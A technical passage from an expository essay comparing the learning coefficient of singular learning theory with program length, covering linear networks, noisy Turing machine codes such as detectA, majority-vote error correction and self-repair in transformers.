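One objection is that the network is badly suited to copying. Many modern networks use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the model becomes y = x + BAx. The identity now requires BA = 0, which has λ = 3,750. The rank-one target requires BA to equal the target minus the identity. This difference has rank 100 for almost every choice of vectors, so the target's λ rises to 5,000. The order of the two λ values now agrees with program length. However, switching universal machines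 changes K by at most a constant, whereas adding the skip connection changes the identity's λ by N²/8, which grows without limit as N increases.

### What survives of the two guarantees

For plain linear networks without skip connections, a short program doesn't guarantee a low λ. The same program can copy inputs of any length N, so program length stays bounded, but the lowest λ for the identity is N²/2, which grows without limit. The zigzag, by contrast, needed a slightly longer program for each larger N.

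The guarantee from λ to K is stronger. An M × N matrix of rank r has r rows and r columns that cross in an invertible block, and the entries in those rows and columns determine all the others. Varadarajan and colleagues use the same fact to separate the used and unused parts of an attention head. The chosen rows and columns contain r(M + N − r) entries, which is at most 2λ. At b bits per entry, a program can store them in 2bλ bits, and recording which rows and columns were chosen adds at most about one bit per entry. So K is at most about 2(b + 1)λ, plus a small amount for the matrix sizes and the decoding routine.

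The number of bits per entry has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a 1 × 1 matrix whose single entry has a million random digits has λ = 1/2, but its shortest program is more than three million bits long.

So at a fixed precision, a low λ guarantees a short program in this family. For the identity, the bound is correct but nearly useless, because it allows 90,000 bits for a program that needs only a few dozen. For random matrices, the bound is close to the actual program length. If the hidden layer has no spare units, a typical matrix of rank r needs about 2bλ bits, or 1,592 bits in the rank-one example. In an experiment that sampled targets at random, K and λ would therefore be almost perfectly proportional, and exceptions such as the identity would almost never appear.

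### Parts that do not interact

The identity is also an extreme case of a modular function, since each output depends on only one input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks tend to be more degenerate, and that learning should therefore favour them. They measure loss by how much a network's outputs on the training data differ from those of the original trained network, so parameter settings with zero loss produce the same outputs as the original on those data.

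Their argument starts from how free directions can interfere with each other. Two weights that never affect the loss each lower λ by 1/2. The two free directions of the cross-shaped loss w1²w2² lower λ by only 1/2 together, because after a move along one, moving along the other raises the loss.

Free directions in separate modules can't interfere in this way. Suppose one module turns x1 into the first half of the output, another turns x2 into the second half, and no weights connect them. The total loss is then a function of the first module's weights plus a function of the second's. According to Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, the two values of λ add in such a sum, and the combined multiplicity is m₁ + m₂ − 1.

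If one activation in the first module feeds into the second, a previously harmless change to the first module may alter that activation and disturb the second module. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count a free direction as safe only if it leaves the shared activation unchanged. Each shared activation adds a constraint, which tends to raise λ.

Real modules are rarely completely separate, so the strength of the connection matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues handle this by measuring λ at a chosen tolerance ε instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero. A connection with weight w changes the loss by an amount proportional to w², so it has no noticeable effect once w falls to about √ε. Between √ε and 1, they estimate that the connection removes a fraction

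1 − 2 · (log w / log ε)

of the degrees of freedom that a connection of weight 1 would remove. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.1 removes two-thirds as many, a weight of 0.01 removes one-third, and a weight of 0.001 removes none. Two connections of weight 0.01 therefore cost as much as one of weight 0.1. The estimate assumes that the constraints are independent, which Bushnaq and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. They suggest using it to find modules, by dividing a network so that the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths, relative to √ε, is as small as possible.

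This case for modularity rests on a calculation that holds the weights between modules fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that letting those weights vary could create further free directions, and that the most degenerate solution to a real task might not be modular. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have such an advantage, but they do not conclude that more separated networks reliably have lower λ.

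Fixing weights at zero can greatly reduce λ in a linear network. A module that copies one number through one hidden unit needs the product of its two weights to be 1, which is one constraint, so its λ is 1/2. A hundred such modules with no possible connections between them have λ = 50. In the fully connected network that computes the same identity map, the other 9,900 entries of the product matrix must also be zero, which adds 4,950 to λ. The constraints that keep the modules separate therefore account for 99% of the identity's λ, and they are left out of the argument because the connecting weights are fixed at zero.

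A modular hidden layer has no advantage in these networks either. For any invertible matrix C, replacing A with CA and B with BC⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. This can turn a hidden layer in which each unit contributes to one output into one in which every unit contributes to all 100. Varadarajan and colleagues prove that the replacement changes neither λ nor m. If degeneracy does favour specialised hidden units, it must be because of the nonlinearities, which prevent most choices of C from preserving the function.

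### When ReLU units switch together

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe how ReLU networks can regain some of the free directions that linear networks have. They call two ReLU units synchronised if the same training examples activate both. A group of synchronised units acts as a small linear network on the data, because on each example either all the units pass their inputs through or all of them output zero. Changes to the group's outgoing weights can then undo a mixing of its incoming weights. If the units' inputs are linearly independent, a group of k has k² free directions, compared with the k rescalings that k unsynchronised units have. Ten synchronised units have 100 free directions instead of 10, which lowers λ by a further 45.

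Redundancy among activations also creates free directions. If one unit's output is always a fixed linear combination of other units' outputs, the next layer can shift weight between them without changing the network's output on the data, which gives one free direction for every unit in the next layer. A similar redundancy in how the output responds to a layer's units also removes second-order terms from the loss, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may remain, so those directions may not be completely free.

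In all of these cases, λ is lower because the network computes fewer distinct things on its data, as a measure of simplicity should be. But as with the zigzag, λ differs from program length when a network repeats the same computation in many places. A hundred separate copies of the three-unit bump network, each with its own input and output and no possible connections to the rest, have a lowest λ of 100 × 3 = 300, while a program can store the bump once and loop. If the copies shared one set of weights, as the units of a convolutional network do, λ would fall to 3.

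## Turing machine codes placed in a continuous space

In the networks discussed so far, λ and program length diverged most when a function repeated one computation in many places, which a program can do with a loop. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program, can also loop, so they offer a fairer comparison. But λ measures how a volume shrinks, which requires a continuous space, and programs are discrete. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge placed programs in a continuous space by letting every symbol of a program be uncertain. Murfet and Troiani developed the construction in *Programs as Singularities*, which they revised in September 2026.

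### From a code to a noisy code

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that sits over one square of the tape, and an internal state. At each step it looks up the current symbol and state in a fixed table, which is the machine's program, or code. The matching row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

The main example in both papers is detectA, which should end in the state "accept" if a string of As and Bs contains an A and in the state "reject" otherwise. It starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first letter.

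| Symbol read | State | Symbol written | Next state | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank | reject | stays |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | stays |
| A | reject | A | accept | stays |
| A | accept | A | accept | stays |
| B | reject | B | reject | moves right |
| B | accept | B | accept | stays |

The machine moves right past Bs until it reaches an A or the end of the string. Once it enters the accept state, it stays there.

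Each row can be filled in 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways, so there are 18⁶, or about 34 million, codes of this size. A synthesis problem consists of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and solving it means finding a code that produces those outputs from those inputs. The output here is the machine's state after a fixed number of steps, t.

A noisy code replaces each entry in the last three columns with a probability distribution over the possible values. A distribution over three symbols needs two parameters, because the third probability follows from the other two. The distribution over two states needs one parameter, and the distribution over moves needs two. Each row therefore has five parameters, and detectA has 30 in total. With N symbols and M states, the count is MN(M + N). Ordinary codes are the corners of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value.

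### One entry, many readings

Running a noisy code requires a rule for how the uncertainty spreads. In both papers, a universal machine simulates the code from a description tape. At each simulated step, it scans the whole table and compares every row's symbol and state with the current ones. When a row matches, the machine copies that row's last three entries to a staging tape and carries them out at the end of the scan. For a table of six rows, one simulated step takes 65 steps of the universal machine.

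The universal machine draws a fresh sample each time it uses an uncertain entry. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* illustrates this with a small machine that shifts a string to the left by the number on a counter. Suppose the counter is 2 with probability h and 0 otherwise. If the counter were sampled once for the whole run, the string would shift by two places or not at all. With repeated draws, the string shifts by two places with probability h², stays put with probability (1 − h)², and shifts by one place with probability 2h(1 − h), even though neither counter value alone could produce a one-place shift.

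The rule also applies to anything the machine computes from an uncertain entry. For example, the state after the first step depends on a next-state entry in the table. In the second step, the universal machine compares that state with every row. Each comparison uses its own copy of the state, computed from a separate reading of the entry, so the copies can disagree.

For example, suppose detectA runs for two steps on the string BA. After the B, the state should be reject and the head should be on the A. Suppose the copy used for the row (A, reject) is misread as accept, while all the others are read correctly. The row (A, reject) then fails to match, and so does the row (A, accept), whose copy was correctly read as reject. With no matching row, the state stays reject, so the machine wrongly rejects a string that contains an A.

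A more careful calculation would track which copies share a source, but it would take much more computation. Murfet and Troiani derive the independent readings from linear logic, a formal system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption. They grant that one could also write down the readings directly, without the logic.

### Why correct machines have the lowest loss

Let e(x) be the probability that a noisy code ends in the wrong state on input x. The likelihood of the correct answer is 1 − e(x), and the loss is the average of −log(1 − e(x)) over the inputs. The loss is never negative, and it is zero when e(x) = 0 for every input in the data, so every correct machine is a minimum. Since e(x) is a polynomial in the parameters, the loss is analytic near these minima, as Watanabe's theory requires.

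Many noisy codes are also minima, because noise in an entry that doesn't affect the answer doesn't increase the loss. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* gives a 14-dimensional family of them for detectA. When each input has one correct output, all the codes that always produce it lie on the boundary of the space, where at least one probability is zero.

The boundary doubles λ. A probability can't be negative, so near a correct code e(x) and the loss both rise in proportion to the chance of a misreading. If only one misreading matters and it has probability w, then ΔL is about w, the share of settings with ΔL below ε is proportional to ε, and λ = 1. With a quadratic loss, λ would be 1/2.

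Murfet and Troiani restore the quadratic form by mixing a small amount μ of coin flipping into both the correct answers and the model's predictions. They credit this technique to Waring, whose master's thesis at the University of Melbourne applied singular learning theory to program synthesis. After smoothing, ΔL near a correct machine equals the average of e(x)² up to constant factors, and every λ is exactly half its unsmoothed value. Values of λ below are for the smoothed loss unless stated otherwise.

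The smoothing matters only when error probabilities are below about μ. A learner needs more than about 1/μ samples to reach that range, and with fewer samples the unsmoothed λ describes its posterior better. Murfet and Troiani suggest a μ so small that an experiment would probably never detect it, in which case the unsmoothed λ would be the better description.

### Error syndromes and influence functions

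Near an ordinary code, the natural coordinates are the probabilities of particular misreadings. For detectA, one of the 30 coordinates is the probability of reading "reject" where the row (A, reject) gives "accept" as the next state. An error syndrome, a term borrowed from the theory of error-correcting codes, lists every reading in one run and, for each misreading, the value the machine read instead.

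The influence function g_i(x) is the rate at which e(x) rises as the probability w_i of misreading i rises from zero. Murfet and Troiani prove that this rate equals the number of readings at which misreading i, with no other mistake in the run, would make the answer on x wrong.

For small probabilities, e(x) is therefore approximately the sum of w_i g_i(x) over all the misreadings. Let H be the average of e(x)² over the inputs. Squaring the sum and averaging it gives

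∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 · (average over inputs of g_i(x) g_j(x))

The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives and describes how H curves. The Hessian of the smoothed loss is flat in the same directions.

A code is nondegenerate if H curves in every direction. Along a direction with components a_i, the quadratic part of H is the average of (Σ a_i g_i(x))² over inputs x, which is zero only if the sum is zero for every x. So a code is nondegenerate exactly when its influence functions are linearly independent, meaning that no misreading's pattern of wrong answers is a linear combination of the others. The condition fails if a misreading never causes a wrong answer, or if two misreadings have the same pattern.

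The condition also depends on the number of inputs. With six inputs, each influence function is a list of six numbers, and at most six such lists can be independent, so a code with 30 parameters is degenerate whichever machine it describes.

Counting flat directions of the Hessian can also give the wrong λ. Suppose two misreadings have the same influence on every input, so that H is proportional to (w1 + w2)². The Hessian is flat in the direction that raises w1 and lowers w2 by the same amount. But w1 and w2 are probabilities, and both are already zero at an ordinary code, so neither can fall. The settings with (w1 + w2)² < ε therefore form a triangle of area ε/2, which gives λ = 1. If negative values were possible, the settings would form a strip, which gives λ = 1/2. Influence functions are never negative either, so misreadings can't cancel each other, and every misreading with some influence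 adds 1/2 to λ.

### detectA in full

Murfet and Troiani work out all the influence functions of detectA when it runs for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, with each string equally likely. Six of the 30 possible misreadings can each cause a wrong answer on their own.

| Row | Misreading | Strings affected, with the number of critical readings |
|---|---|---|
| (blank, reject) | next state accept, not reject | B: 1 |
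| (A, reject) | next state reject, not accept | BA: 1 |
| (A, accept) | next state reject, not accept | A, AB and AA: 1 each |
| (B, reject) | next state accept, not reject | B: 1, BA: 1, BB: 2 |
| (B, reject) | head stays, not right | BA: 2 |
| (B, reject) | head moves left, not right | BA: 1 |

Most of the table is easy to understand. A machine that has just accepted must stay in accept, so a misreading in the row (A, accept) spoils the result for every string that starts with A. The symbols the machine writes after finding an A have no effect, because it never leaves accept.

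Three of the six misreadings affect only BA, so their influence functions are multiples of one another. Only four of the six influence functions are therefore independent, and H curves in only four of the 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani observe that two of the flat directions increase one misreading while decreasing another, and both point outside the space of noisy codes. By the triangle argument, these two directions don't lower λ.

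We can now calculate λ exactly, which goes beyond their tables. Suppose the six next-state entries are all correct, and the head always moves right after reading a B in the state reject. Then all six answers are correct after two steps, whatever the other entries are. These conditions set eight probabilities to zero and leave 22 parameters free, so λ ≤ 8/2 = 4.

Six of the eight misreadings appear in the table above, and each adds 1/2. The other two would take the machine from accept back to reject on a blank or on a B. They cause errors only in combination with other misreadings, because a correct run never reaches those rows. For example, the machine can reach the row (B, accept) by writing a B over the A it found, or by moving right from the A in AB. Each such combination requires a product of probabilities to be small, as in the cross-shaped loss w1²w2², where two parameters together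 added 1/2. The two misreadings can combine with separate other misreadings, so each adds another 1/2 and λ = 4.

For this small program, neither half the number of parameters (15) nor half the number of curved directions (2) gives the right answer.

Murfet and Troiani also discuss another implementation of detectA, which a sampler found in the 2021 experiments. This machine overwrites Bs with blanks as it moves right, and moves left when it finds an A. They compare the two machines for a single misreading, in the row (A, reject), and find the same influence function. The same method as above gives λ = 4 for this machine too. The codes differ only in entries that can change gradually without causing wrong answers, so a path of perfect noisy codes joins them. Murfet and Troiani argue that two algorithms with the same output can have different geometry, but λ is the same for these two machines.

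### Separate control paths

Some features of a program appear in the Hessian without changing λ. Suppose a machine checks the first letter of its input, then runs one routine on strings that start with A and another on strings that start with B. A misreading in the A routine can't cause a wrong answer on a B string, because the machine never runs that routine on B strings.

If i is a misreading in the A routine and j is a misreading in the B routine, then on every input either g_i(x) or g_j(x) is zero, so the average of their product is zero. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros in the entries that pair the two routines. The rows of the code that examine the first letter affect both kinds of string, so any of their Hessian entries can be nonzero. Murfet and Troiani describe this block pattern as the geometric signature of control flow.

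This resembles a network with two modules. The zeros show that the program has separate parts, but they don't make the code more degenerate, since every influential misreading in either routine still adds 1/2 to λ. The number of entries in those parts therefore still determines λ. If no string in the data starts with B, the whole B routine becomes unconstrained, like a silent unit, and λ falls.

### A bound from code length

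The main theorem of *Geometry of Program Synthesis* makes the argument from unused entries precise. Let the space of noisy codes allow N symbols and M states. Assume that each input has one correct output, that the inputs use only some of the N symbols, and that at least one machine in the space solves the task within the fixed number of steps. Among the machines that solve it, find the one with the smallest product of states used, M′, and symbols used, N′, counting all the input symbols. Then

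λ ≤ ½ (M + N) · M′N′

The proof is short. A machine that uses M′ states and N′ symbols can reach only M′N′ rows of the table. The other rows can contain anything, so only the reachable rows matter. Each has M + N parameters, so λ is at most M′N′(M + N)/2. The factor of 1/2 assumes that the loss rises at most quadratically, as the smoothed loss does. For the unsmoothed loss in the 2021 paper, the same argument gives a bound twice as large.

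The theorem is useful when the space is much larger than the program. A space with ten symbols and ten states has 2,000 parameters, and detectA needs only six rows, so the theorem lowers the bound from 1,000, half the parameter count, to 60. In its own space of three symbols and two states, detectA uses every row, and the theorem gives 15, which is no better than half the parameter count. The exact value at two steps was 4, because many entries within the used rows are also free. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* points out that, in general, λ depends on how a machine uses each state and symbol, while M′N′ counts only how many it uses.

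For fixed M and N, the bound supports the claim that a short program guarantees a low λ, although a fixed space contains only finitely many machines. If the space grows while the program stays the same, the bound grows in proportion to M + N, and part of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose some inputs must be accepted and others rejected. At its last step, any solution must take the next state from one row for some of the accepted inputs and from a different row for some of the rejected ones. The next-state entry in each of these two rows has M − 1 wrong values, and a single wrong value at the last step makes the answer wrong. So λ is at least 2(M − 1)/2 = M − 1 for every solution, however short its program.

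As in the tanh networks, unused capacity can raise the lowest λ without limit. Here the cause is the notation, which gives each state its own symbol, so naming one of M states takes M − 1 parameters rather than the roughly log₂ M needed in binary. Murfet and Troiani say that nothing in the theory prevents a universal machine from spelling out its states and symbols in binary, but the calculations would be much harder to do by hand.

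The theorem also measures program length more coarsely than K does. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* argues that M′N′ agrees with Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant factor when the output is a string on the tape and the machine has enough time. This holds when the space is fixed, because each row then takes a fixed number of bits. But if the number of states M grows while the alphabet stays fixed, a machine that uses every state has a code of order M log M bits, while the theorem's bound grows like M². So the bound doesn't show that λ and K agree up to a constant factor.

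### Estimating λ by sampling

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* also reports sampling experiments on two tasks. The strings had random lengths within set limits, and each letter was equally likely to be A or B. A Markov chain sampler explored the noisy codes, starting from a uniform prior, and sampled from softened versions of the posterior at five temperatures. A higher temperature gives the data less weight. According to Watanabe's theory, the average total loss rises approximately linearly with temperature, with slope λ.

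Each detectA dataset had 200 strings of at least four letters, and the machine ran for ten steps. The reported estimate for each setting is an average over four datasets, with 20,000 samples per chain.

| Longest string | Estimated λ, temperatures near log 500 | Estimated λ, temperatures near log 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The standard deviations range from 1.0 to 3.5. All the estimates are well below 15, half the number of parameters, and roughly within the bound of 8 that the paper derives from the 14-dimensional family of solutions. For the unsmoothed loss, that bound should be 16. The paper presents the estimates as rough and says accurate ones would need much longer chains.

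The second task, parityCheck, is to accept a string if it has as many As as Bs. The machine in the paper crosses off one A and one B at a time, using four symbols and six states, so the space has 240 parameters. With 100 strings per dataset, 42 steps and 2,000 samples per chain, the estimates were 4.4, 4.0 and 3.9 for maximum string lengths of five, six and seven.

These values are too low to be the true λ. With six states and both answers present in the data, λ must be at least M − 1 = 5, or 10 for the unsmoothed loss. Many of the samples may have been near noisy codes that reject almost everything, and rejecting is correct for about four-fifths of these strings. A similar effect could explain why the detectA estimates fall as the strings get longer. Only about 3% of the strings contain no A when the longest has seven letters, and about 2% when the longest has ten, so a code that nearly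 always accepts becomes harder to tell from a correct one. The experiments show that sampling over noisy codes can find working programs for detectA, but they provide little evidence about how λ relates to program length.

### Programs as phases

Codes that do well without solving the task are a general problem for program synthesis, and *Geometry of Program Synthesis* describes them in terms from physics. A phase, such as ice or water, is a stable state of a system that includes a vast number of microscopic arrangements. By analogy, a program is a region of noisy codes around an ordinary code. As the number of examples n grows, the posterior shifts to a more accurate program, and the paper compares this shift to a first-order phase transition such as melting.

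Before that shift, the search can get stuck. The paper calls regions "siren minima" if their low λ makes up for their higher loss, giving them a lower free energy than any correct solution. It suggests they are one reason program synthesis by gradient descent often fails on complex problems, but doesn't test this experimentally. Since λ can't be negative, a region can't be a siren if its excess loss is more than λ log n / n, where λ is the correct solution's. More examples, or a solution with a lower λ, would therefore make the search more reliable.

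For detectA with λ = 8 and 200 examples, the cutoff is about 0.21. A noisy code that accepts any input with 97% probability has an excess loss of about 0.13 on strings of four to seven letters. This is below the cutoff, so the formula doesn't rule out the code as a siren.

Changing the programming language can also help the search. One could give the universal machine special states that run a subroutine, so that a code could invoke a complicated operation with a single entry. This would change λ for every task that uses the subroutine. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* suggests that a designer could take the shape of the loss into account when choosing the language. It also proposes fitting codes to partly random behaviour, such as that of a partly trained reinforcement learning agent, to find an algorithm that approximates what the agent does.

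The same ideas could apply to neural networks, with weights replacing noisy codes as the continuous space. *From SLT to AIT* takes this approach and derives error bounds for Bayesian learning over the weights. *Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further and proposes that deep learning already performs a tractable form of program synthesis, a hypothesis that singular learning theory might help make precise.

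Murfet and Troiani draw a philosophical conclusion they call structural Bayesianism. The posterior probability near a program depends not only on how well the program predicts the data, but also on how slight changes to its parts affect it, which depends on its internal workings. Two programs that give identical answers can therefore have different posterior probabilities. Programs that correct their own misreadings are a natural place to look for such a difference. Murfet and Troiani take this as a reason to treat interpretability, the study of how trained models compute their outputs, as a mathematical science.

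The Hessian of a machine with separate control paths supports part of this view, since a program's structure does affect the shape of the loss. It's less clear that the posterior favours programs people would call simple or well designed. λ is lower when fewer of a program's entries would spoil an answer on the data if misread, but a program with few such entries needn't be short.

### What depends on the setup

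These results hold for a fixed number of steps, and for detectA the bound on λ depends on that number. What the machine writes on the blank square after a string of Bs makes no difference at two steps, but it does at three. If the machine writes an A after the string B and stays there, it then reads that A and accepts. For longer runs we need two further conditions, that the machine never writes an A over a blank or over a B while in the state reject. These raise the number of conditions from eight to ten and the bound on λ from 4 to 5, although the code is the same.

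Choosing t large enough for every correct machine to halt may not avoid this. Murfet and Troiani point out that λ also depends on runs with misreadings, which may never halt even if the correct run does. They treat the fixed t as a limitation of the current theory and suggest it might be possible to show that such machines receive very little posterior probability.

The restriction to finitely many inputs is milder in principle, because a machine can only read a limited stretch of tape in t steps, so only finitely many inputs can lead to different behaviour. In practice, calculations by hand use very few inputs, and a code can look more degenerate on six strings than it would on a wider range.

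The universal machine in both papers is also not truly universal, because it can run only machines whose states and symbols fit its own alphabet. A large enough alphabet can fit any finite set of machines, but by the bound above, enlarging the alphabet can raise λ.

The choice of universal machine matters most for any comparison with program length. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a particular program, skips the computation and takes the answer from a built-in table. Misreadings in the skipped computation then have no effect, so the loss no longer reflects the structure of that part. A different way of making codes continuous would also change the geometry. Murfet and Troiani expect many such constructions to retain some relation between λ and program length, because unused entries would usually still be free to vary. However, they see no reason for most of these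 constructions to reflect how a program works in any detail.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, but switching machines changes it by at most the length of a translator program. Murfet and Troiani know of no corresponding theorem for λ, and say it's unclear what such a theorem could state.

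## Programs that correct their own read errors

A program can tolerate an occasional misreading of its code if it repeats its work and takes a majority vote. Von Neumann used this method to show that a machine with unreliable parts can still compute reliably. Voting can also lower λ without changing the code's length or the function it computes, so two programs of equal length can differ in degeneracy.

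### One symbol, read several times

Suppose the machine misreads one symbol of a noisy code with probability ε at each reading, and always reads the other symbols correctly. The program is robust to s misreadings of that symbol if it gives the right answer on every input whenever at most s readings are wrong, whichever they are, so every correct program is robust to zero misreadings.

If a program is robust to s misreadings, a wrong answer requires at least s + 1 of them. The readings are independent, so the probability of a wrong answer, e(ε), has no terms of degree below s + 1 in ε. The smoothed loss is within constant factors of the average of e², so λ depends on the lowest power of ε in e².

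A lemma from 2024 shows that this power is at least s + 2. The coefficient of ε^t in e² is the sum, over j, of the coefficient of ε^j in e times the coefficient of ε^(t−j) in e. When t is at most s + 1, either j or t−j is at most s, so every product contains a zero coefficient. The symbol therefore contributes at most 1/(s+2) to λ, whereas an unprotected symbol can contribute 1/2.

Continuing the same argument gives a stronger bound. Both powers in a nonzero product must be at least s + 1, so e² starts at order 2s + 2 and the contribution is at most 1/(2s+2).

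Majority voting reaches this stronger bound. If the machine reads a symbol three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³. The squared error is close to 9ε⁴ for small ε, so the contribution to λ is 1/4, below the lemma's bound of 1/3.

| Readings | Misreadings corrected (s) | Chance of a wrong majority | Bound from the 2024 lemma | Contribution to λ |
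|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | about 3ε² | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2 | about 10ε³ | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 3 | about 35ε⁴ | 1/5 | 1/8 |

To keep the squared error below 10⁻⁸, ε must be below 0.0001 with a single reading, but only below about 0.0058 with three readings and a vote. After a million samples, a difference of 1/4 in λ makes the posterior mass near the voting program about 32 times larger than near the program without the vote, ignoring constants. The program without the vote can be just as long, because unused entries add length without adding to λ.

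This saving depends on the machine drawing a fresh sample each time it reads the symbol. Suppose the code instead stores the symbol in three places and the machine reads each copy once. The vote then fails if the machine misreads any two copies, so e is about w1w2 + w1w3 + w2w3, where each w is the error probability of one copy. For small δ, the volume of settings with e below δ is proportional to δ^(3/2), so λ = 3/4. Storing three copies therefore raises the symbol's contribution to λ by half, whereas rereading a single copy halves it.

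### From one symbol to a whole code

Murfet and Troiani prove a version for many symbols at once. If a machine gives the right answer despite any C misreadings of its code, then λ is at most d/(2(C+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With d = 1 and C = 1, this bound is 1/4, the same value as for the majority vote.

No machine in Murfet and Troiani's setup can correct every misreading, though, because if the next state is misread at the last step, no later step can correct it. They therefore apply the bound to a chosen set of misreadings and fix the probability of all the others at zero.

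For detectA, the machine that checks a string for an A, 24 of the 30 misreadings never cause a wrong answer on their own. Using these 24 with C = 1 gives a bound of 24/4 = 6. The machine doesn't correct every pair of them, since two cause wrong answers when combined with others.

The exact λ on this restricted space is only 1. Of the eight probabilities that had to be zero in the earlier calculation, six are now fixed at zero, and the other two contribute 1/2 each. The bound is loose because most of the 24 entries are unused, and the definition of error correction doesn't distinguish an entry the program protects from one it never needs.

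The bounds for single symbols add up across a code for some values of s, but not all. They add up when s = 1, because a program that tolerates any one misreading of each symbol also tolerates any one misreading in the whole set. The theorem then applies with C = 1, and each parameter contributes at most 1/4.

For larger s the sum can be too low. Suppose a program has a main routine and a backup, each controlled by one symbol, and fails only if it misreads both. The program can misread either symbol alone any number of times without failing, so both single-symbol bounds are zero. But the loss is proportional to w1²w2² (the cross-shaped loss), so λ = 1/2. To use the theorem with C = 2 or more, one has to check combinations of misreadings in different places.

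### The price of voting

If a program reads each of its k entries once per run and any misreading makes the answer wrong, its λ is k/2. A longer program can run the same routine three times and take a vote, using v extra entries to control the repetition and the vote. If the vote corrects any single misreading in the routine and the extra entries are unprotected, the longer program's λ is at most k/4 + v/2. This is lower than k/2 whenever v is less than k/2. With k = 100 and v = 20, for example, the longer program's λ is at most 35, compared with 50 for the shorter one.

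A vote that works this well is hard to build on a Turing machine. One misreading might make a run overwrite the saved input, erase an earlier vote or continue past the time limit, and the other two runs can't correct that. Murfet and Troiani consider it an important open question whether error correction can lower λ on balance. They say simple majority voting seems to help if the correcting code can't itself be misread, and they see the lack of protection for that code as the real problem. Çapuni and Gács have constructed general fault-tolerant Turing machines under some conditions, but their construction doesn't settle how the extra code affects λ here.

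If voting is possible with few extra digits, it also threatens the guarantee that a low λ means a short program. With 2s + 1 runs, the routine contributes at most k/(2s+2) to λ, which shrinks towards zero as s grows. Counting the runs takes only about log₂ s extra digits. A routine of k random bits could then have a λ far below k, although almost no such routine has a much shorter program.

Specifying the routine still takes bits with voting, however. A majority of many runs is right only if a single run is right more than half the time. For 100 two-valued entries, the noisy codes that meet this condition make up about 2^(−580) of the space, so specifying one takes about 580 bits. This number doesn't depend on the number of samples n, so it belongs to the constant term of the free energy, and λ omits it. Without voting, the corresponding number is about 525 + 50 log₂ n bits, or roughly 1,020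 bits at a thousand samples. Voting reduces the part that grows with n, but the total stays well above the 100 bits needed to write the routine down.

### Self-repair in trained networks

Trained transformers show a behaviour called self-repair, which resembles error correction. When researchers disable (ablate) a component that matters for a task, later components often partly compensate.

The best-studied case is the language model GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help produce "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the margin between the model's scores (logits) for the right and wrong names. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads raised their combined direct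 contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes some of the repair.

Transformers also rescale their internal activations, a step called normalisation, which can hide damage on its own. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the scale fixed and could identify the backups even more reliably. Their evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Their method ranks heads by how much more important they become after the removal. This ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

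Researchers disagree about how the backups work. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant parts that switch on when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active in the intact model and push against the main signal, so removing the signal releases them. They tested this by gradually varying the signal in four language models that judged statements true or false. A part that switches on after a failure should stay constant until the signal is mostly gone. Instead, 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those moved against it.

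Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the same linear rule, and all seven moved against the signal. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well, since the backup heads contributed before any name movers were disabled and responded more as more of them were. But the evidence for the linear rule comes mainly from one kind of true-or-false question with a one-word answer.

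Self-repair also weakens with size in at least one family of models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the margin. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than this, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38. The smaller model has heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and they suppressed it less after the removal.

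Gupta and colleagues suggest that those heads arise because middle layers of small models favour the right name too strongly and later heads learn to correct the excess. On that view, repair is a side effect of a correction the model needs anyway. The two broadly rise and fall together during training, but Gupta and colleagues say this doesn't establish the cause. Murfet and Troiani cite a different suggestion, that evolution in the presence of noise tends to produce error-correcting codes. Whether gradient descent favours error correction in transformers is unknown.

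Even where repair is real, it needn't lower λ. Ablation is a large change, while λ depends on how the loss responds to very small changes in the weights. In the closest experiment, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits with a deliberately poor rounding scheme. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54, so the network offset about 68% of the drop. If it offset the same share of every small error, the range of acceptable weights would be about three times as wide at every tolerance. The loss would be flatter, but λ would stay the same. Repair lowers λ, as a majority vote does, only if it completely cancels the first-order effect of an error.

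Transformers also lack the fresh readings that made voting effective. A wrong weight stays wrong every time the network uses it, so protection has to come from other weights. Even a perfect backup, like the routine above, gives λ = 1/2, the same as one unprotected weight.

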